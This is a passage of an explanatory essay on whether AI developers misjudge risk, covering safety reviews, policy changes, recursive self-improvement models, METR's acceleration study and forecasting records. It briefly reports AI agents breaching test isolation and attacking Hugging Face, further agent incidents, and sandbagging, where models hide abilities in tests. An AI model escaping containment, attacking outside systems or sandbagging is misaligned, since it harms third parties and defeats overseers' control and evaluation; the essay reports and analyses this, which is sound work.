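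The sample is distorted in the other direction too, because correct predictions of safety rarely make the news. If a company judges a hundred test environments secure and three leak, the public hears only about the three that leaked. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is useful because it supplies the missing total, at least for one kind of test at one company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

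In the same months, two leading developers each wrongly believed that their models were cut off from the internet, and each took weeks or months to discover the mistake. These incidents cannot show that companies underestimate risk most of the time.

### What outside reviewers have disputed

Outsiders have reviewed some company assessments, usually on terms the company set. Anthropic gave its 2025 pilot report to METR and to Anthropic's own stress-testing team. Both could read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and Anthropic asked both whether withholding them was appropriate. The edits it made in response to their comments clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards.

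After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend a total of six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

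That week includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June, or the six days afterward when OpenAI still had not noticed the attack. The reviewers could study how the agents behaved, but they could not judge how well the staff had responded to earlier signs, which is the part most relevant to bias. However, METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

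Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about what Opus 5 could do. The model had failed some research experiments partly because it sat idle, and he objected that no competent user would let it waste eight hours of a 24-hour study costing $10,000. He argued that the relevant measure is how much a skilled user can get out of the model. He did not dispute the alignment risk rating, which he thought was what one would expect from the company's findings.

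As with Mythos 5.2, he objected to a judgement about ability, not to the alignment rating. Outsiders can dispute whether a model has met a threshold for automated research, but it is much harder to say what evidence would show that a risk is "low" rather than "very low".

### Rules that changed

A company can also avoid the consequences of an unwelcome safety assessment by changing how it has committed to respond. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is the familiar argument that rivals would go ahead anyway.

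The change affects what the company will do about a risk, not how large it thinks the risk is, so it is not in itself a biased assessment. But outsiders can no longer treat the company's decision to keep working as an implicit claim that its safeguards are adequate, as they could under the old rule.

The change could even make assessments more honest. If admitting that safeguards are inadequate would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to find them adequate. Without that penalty, they are freer to report a higher risk, but the report no longer forces anyone to act.

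If companies won't promise to stop, the power to make them stop matters more. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, criticised a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin could not tell whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would qualify.

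Häggström understands why Anthropic doesn't trust a government that has been hostile to it with broader powers. Anthropic has also said it will rewrite the part of the draft that restricts state laws. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof, which matters because evidence is so scarce that whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose. Under the draft, the government would have to show that there is a danger before it could stop a company. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before release.

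OpenAI has also changed its rules. In the GPT-5.6 card, it graded only cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. It no longer graded persuasion, and it moved sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests, to a separate research category. OpenAI still had an outside group, Apollo Research, test for sandbagging, but the result could not raise the model's official risk level. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed these categories because they were about to become inconvenient. Companies also have ordinary reasons to revise tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced some of its self-improvement tests because models were nearing the maximum score on one and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under test conditions.

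### Cautious decisions and what they cost

Both companies have sometimes assumed the worst when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats the models as if they could. It therefore filters conversations in real time, controls who is exempt from the filters, and pays outsiders to find flaws in them. Even with these protections, it describes the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but not negligible.

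OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the cheapest and least capable. OpenAI says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier ones, but also hinder legitimate users. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for ways to defeat its protections. In June, OpenAI justified releasing Sol in phases by saying that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

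These ratings placed some burden on the companies, but they did not prevent a release. A precautionary rating is less of a burden once a company has built the required safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that when the protections are in place, determining precisely whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. Decisions that stop work are better evidence that a company is willing to reach conclusions it doesn't like.

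OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026. It suspended internal use of its long-running model until it had built new safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, it locked away the research model responsible and delayed its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after further incidents involving its agents.

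Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. They show that the companies were willing to make sacrifices after seeing a failure, but not that the companies had judged the danger correctly beforehand. In that respect, the pauses resemble NASA's grounding of the shuttle after the Challenger disaster.

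Two decisions about OpenAI's Astra models are better evidence of foresight. In September the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI reached both conclusions before the public had used the models and against its commercial interests, so those interests do not always determine its assessments. Still, by November OpenAI had rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so withholding the earlier version may only have delayed a release.

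## Why is it hard to anticipate AI that speeds up AI research?

Pausing after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did in 2026, works only if there is enough time between the first warning and serious harm. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten that time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, that faster research could outpace the ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. How much faster research will get is hard to foresee, because people have poor intuitions about accelerating growth and very different futures can look almost the same at the start.

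### How people misjudge growth

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) describes psychology experiments in which people had to continue a rising series. In one task, a pollution index rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and participants guessed its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Most people guessed far too low. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The error was larger for faster growth. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities helped.

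*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), by the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, describes a similar error. In an American survey, people imagined buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, then said how much they would repay in total and what interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 is likely to say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer repays the loan monthly and so owes much less than $1,000 on average. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. Households that made larger errors also borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones.

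AI researchers are less likely to make this mistake in its simplest form, because they usually plot progress on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. But if AI makes research faster, each doubling takes less time than the last and the line bends upwards. Someone who assumes the line will stay straight will underestimate future progress, much as Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants underestimated exponential growth.

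These experiments do not show that low guesses are always wrong, because they defined the right answer as the one that continued the series. Growth outside the laboratory usually slows eventually. An epidemic, for example, runs out of people to infect. Someone who always guesses below the trend would fail the pollution task but might predict the final size of an epidemic well. To know whether guessing below the trend is a mistake for AI, we need to know what drives the growth and what could stop it.

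### From Good's argument to a condition

In 1965 Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". This doesn't necessarily follow, because a better machine finds improvements faster but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made this the central issue and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

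In a 1995 economic model by Charles Jones, the rate of new discoveries depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have discovered so far. Tom Davidson applied similar ideas to the automation of AI research in 2023. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth asked whether software could keep improving faster and faster even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that writers often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost. Progress is self-sustaining when it accelerates without more staff or computing power. An intelligence explosion, in the strict mathematical sense, means that capabilities become infinite in a finite time. I. J. Good treated automatable research as enough for an intelligence explosion, but automated research could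 still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

### The mathematics of the loop

Let *A* be software efficiency. If *A* doubles, a company needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. In a simple version of Jones's model, the growth rate of *A* (in per cent per month, say) is proportional to

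*R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how much harder improvements become once the easy ones have gone.

Now suppose AI does all the research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. When *A* doubles, research effort doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The remaining improvements are harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

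The outcome depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β, known as the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of efficiency is quicker than the last if *r* is above 1, and slower if *r* is below 1. The table shows how long a series of doublings takes if β is 1 and the first one takes 4 months.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Two doublings | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
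|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.5 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 8.6 months | 27 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. They take less than two years in the fastest case and almost seven in the slowest, yet after two doublings the three cases are only about five weeks apart. A company could lose that much time to a failed training run, and measurements of software efficiency are not precise enough to reveal such a small difference. Once the data clearly distinguish the cases, most of the time to prepare for the fastest one has passed.

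Small mistakes about *r* have large effects, so honest forecasters can be far off in either direction. Someone who assumes that *r* is 1 expects ten doublings in 40 months. If *r* is really 1.2, the doublings take 17 months less than that, and if it is 0.8, they take 41 months more. The equation gives no reason to think that people underestimate the speed more often than they overestimate it.

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 analysis, with 1.2 in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and divide the first growth rate by the second. This method works only if progress has been fairly steady, so it would become less reliable if the loop were already speeding up progress.

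The equation cannot hold forever when *r* is above 1. At 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 31 months. Something has to stop the process before then, but the equation can't be used to predict what will stop it or when.

### What the simple model leaves out

AI research needs chips as well as researchers. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, most of them would have to wait for their experiments to run, unless they could plan better experiments and need fewer of them. Two members of the Cunningham team had earlier tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive.

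People also still do part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the job is only twice as fast.

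Delays matter more as the loop speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. With *r* at 1.2, the tenth doubling in the table would take about five weeks. But if each doubling requires a new model, and training and testing it takes two months regardless of the researchers' skill, doublings cannot become that short.

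A company can also add a delay on purpose. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. Two weeks would barely slow a loop that takes a year, but would add 40% to one that takes five weeks. The newsletter is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company keeps its promise.

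AI may also improve only the parts of research where progress is easy. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. METR tested a similar idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. METR published the test in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

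Even large gains can run out. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Suppose training requires two processes, run one after the other, that each take ten days. If AI makes one of them ten times faster, the total falls from 20 days to 11, but speeding up that process further can't bring the total below ten. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration only temporarily. An observer in the middle of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

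Other omissions make the simple model underestimate the acceleration. It holds the number of chips fixed, but a company with better AI earns more money and can buy more chips. This economic loop is slower, because data centres take time to build, but it could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not.

In a METR (2026) note about the paper, two of its authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", which is much weaker than predicting one.

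### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the feedback loop was in September 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. In past data, doubling training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If *r* is 1, progress sustains itself only when those 4.5 points also double the company's effective research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

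The actual figure appears to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by roughly half, so the loop has only about 56% of the strength it needs.

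The paper therefore concludes that AI progress was not sustaining itself, but that the loop seemed to be getting stronger. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the most recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of past software progress. The paper assumes that efficiency triples each year, but also lists other published estimates. The next table repeats the calculation with some of those estimates, keeping the paper's assumption that research effort has tripled each year.

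| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r* | Research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although the highest estimate implies that it is. The 9% figure is likely inflated, and the lowest estimate covers only part of the training process. Still, disagreement about how fast software improved in the past is enough to change whether we should expect the loop to sustain itself in the future.

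A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. At a strength of 0.56, each improvement leads to another 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.31, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. So if staff and computing keep growing at their usual pace, the speed of software progress eventually levels off at 2.3 times what it would be without the loop. At a strength of 0.8 it levels off at 5 times, at 0.9 it levels off at 10 times, and at 1 there is no limit. A small error in measuring the loop's strength therefore matters more as the strength approaches 1.

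### What the companies measure

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Its evidence includes a self-improvement index, which tests models on tasks such as debugging research systems, making code for chips run faster and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the index, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them. The score does not mean that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to full automation, and it does not show whether an improved model is better at making the next improvement, which a feedback loop requires.

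Spending on AI has risen sharply too. Willison reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the typical researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents valuable, but they measure the resources used in research rather than its results.

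Anthropic reported that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 won half of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These comparisons are more relevant than the amount of code because choosing what to do next is one of the tasks people have kept for themselves.

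The largest estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research come from asking staff. By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

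People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but the experiment is a reason not to treat people's estimates of their own speedup as measurements. The programmers overestimated the effect of AI, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's work would lead one to expect an underestimate.

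Companies can also overlook acceleration because of how they frame the question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's discussion of automated research in its February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was the company's reliance on a staff survey. Another was that its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

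### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. Using scores on a version of the Epoch index, it estimated that Anthropic had improved its models about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

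AI progress can accelerate without AI doing any of the research, because a new technique can also raise the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to the arrival of a new technique, reasoning models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also thought that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. AI's share of the acceleration grew later.

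The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also says that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

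METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. A feedback loop about half as strong as self-sustaining progress requires could also roughly double the pace of improvement, so this speedup does not show that progress sustains itself.

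Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. Independent forecasters therefore have to estimate the strength of the feedback loop without that evidence.

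Outsiders also see the newest models late. METR's estimate included three models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which used fewer of these data points, had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. He was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people, including its own team.

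Anthropic's decisions about its threshold show how awkward the timing is. In August, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said it had not reached the required doubling of pace. On 9 November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold either, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. If Anthropic had waited until its existing models met the threshold, it would have decided later and had less time to put the required safeguards in place.

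## Have forecasters in fact underestimated AI progress?

When Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, it relied on a forecast of its future models, which nobody can check yet. But many earlier predictions about AI can be checked, because the dates they were made for have passed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how AI would score on tests, but they have often overestimated what it would do in ordinary workplaces. Even people who used AI in their own work have misjudged how much it was helping them.

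### How to score a forecast

The standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on particular threats made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They were asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts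 8.6%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If no AI had reached the gold standard by then, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.0005.

One missed forecast is weak evidence of bias. If someone gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events, about one of them should happen, and their average Brier score would still be an excellent 0.02. The Brier score also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, because it squares each error. To find bias, we have to check whether the errors are in the same direction.

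### Scores on tests

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the median forecast was that a model would solve 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecast was so high, but a Google model scored 50.3% within a year.

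Steinhardt (2022) acknowledged in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on the MATH benchmark was much faster than forecasters had predicted. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The forecasting site limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may have made them look more confident than they were. Steinhardt's own later forecasts for mid-2023 were much better, with the MATH result slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU result somewhat above it. This suggests that people can correct the error once they notice it.

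The forecasts that tournament participants made in 2022 were still too low. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

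Better language models raised all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500.

The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants captured 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than an algorithm that simply continued the current trend.

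The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing group of scientists, economists, company staff and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years early. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

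In spring 2026 LEAP asked forecasters to predict METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

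The expert forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. A few weeks earlier, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, admits to a similar mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

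Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In his view, readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

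Forecasters underestimated progress most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, which could take years, but AI had also solved hundreds of lesser open problems by October.

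Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so his verdict suits his position. But he also lists his own errors, most of which were in the same direction as those he now criticises in others.

### Forecasts that were about right

Forecasters predicted AI progress during 2025 reasonably well in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results, and Lifland and Kokotajlo give the figures for SWE-bench Verified.

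| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Whether forecasters underestimated AI progress therefore depends a good deal on which group one considers, since one group predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, while most of another did not expect AI to reach it even a year later.

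### Predictions that came too early

Some famous predictions have overestimated AI progress. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Those four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, was correct. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than sensible ones, so four misses in five is not a typical failure rate.

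A missed deadline can be a small error. Amodei's prediction about code missed its deadline, but by mid-2026 his company, Anthropic, said that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. That is about as late as Todd's rule of thumb would suggest. The prediction about radiologists was wrong by much more.

The most detailed predictions to grade come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes AI automating programming, then research, and reaching superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July and, with Halstead, to 70–90% in August.

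Progress on individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in the forecasters' original graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from their actual model, it grew at 104% of the predicted pace.

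The 65% also depends on averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, though the graders considered this a worse measure. They were grading their own predictions, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Todd adds that *AI 2027* described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. They therefore expected some of the lag behind the scenario.

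Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved later and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, his median date for an automated coder was late 2029. He defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. He had moved the date to mid-2028 by April and to November 2027 by August.

METR's study of Anthropic then surprised even him. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately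 slowed down.

*AI 2027* therefore overestimated progress on test scores and, if METR is right, underestimated the feedback loop. But the evidence for that underestimate is a single estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who objected that the redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is herself alarmed, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

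The new dates are also forecasts, so they cannot count as evidence that earlier forecasts were too late. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were correcting for information they should have used months earlier. He puts the chance of AI that could fully automate research in 2027 slightly below 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the whole method overestimates AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to the tests, which have to use tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. Naam uses little or no data from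 Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable figures, so his conclusion could hold for OpenAI even if METR is right about Anthropic.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers in an early-2025 experiment by METR did not know how much AI was helping them, even though they were using it themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects and had on average five years' experience with their own project. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed or forbade AI for each job at random, with equal odds.

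They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available at the time. They had defined the tasks in advance, so AI could not look better just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%, although the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 39%). They misjudged AI's effect but predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

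METR also asked outsiders, 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economics experts, to predict the result and paid them for accuracy. They did worse, with the machine-learning experts predicting a saving of 38% and the economists 39%. If a professional stake in AI had caused the optimism, the economists should have been noticeably less optimistic.

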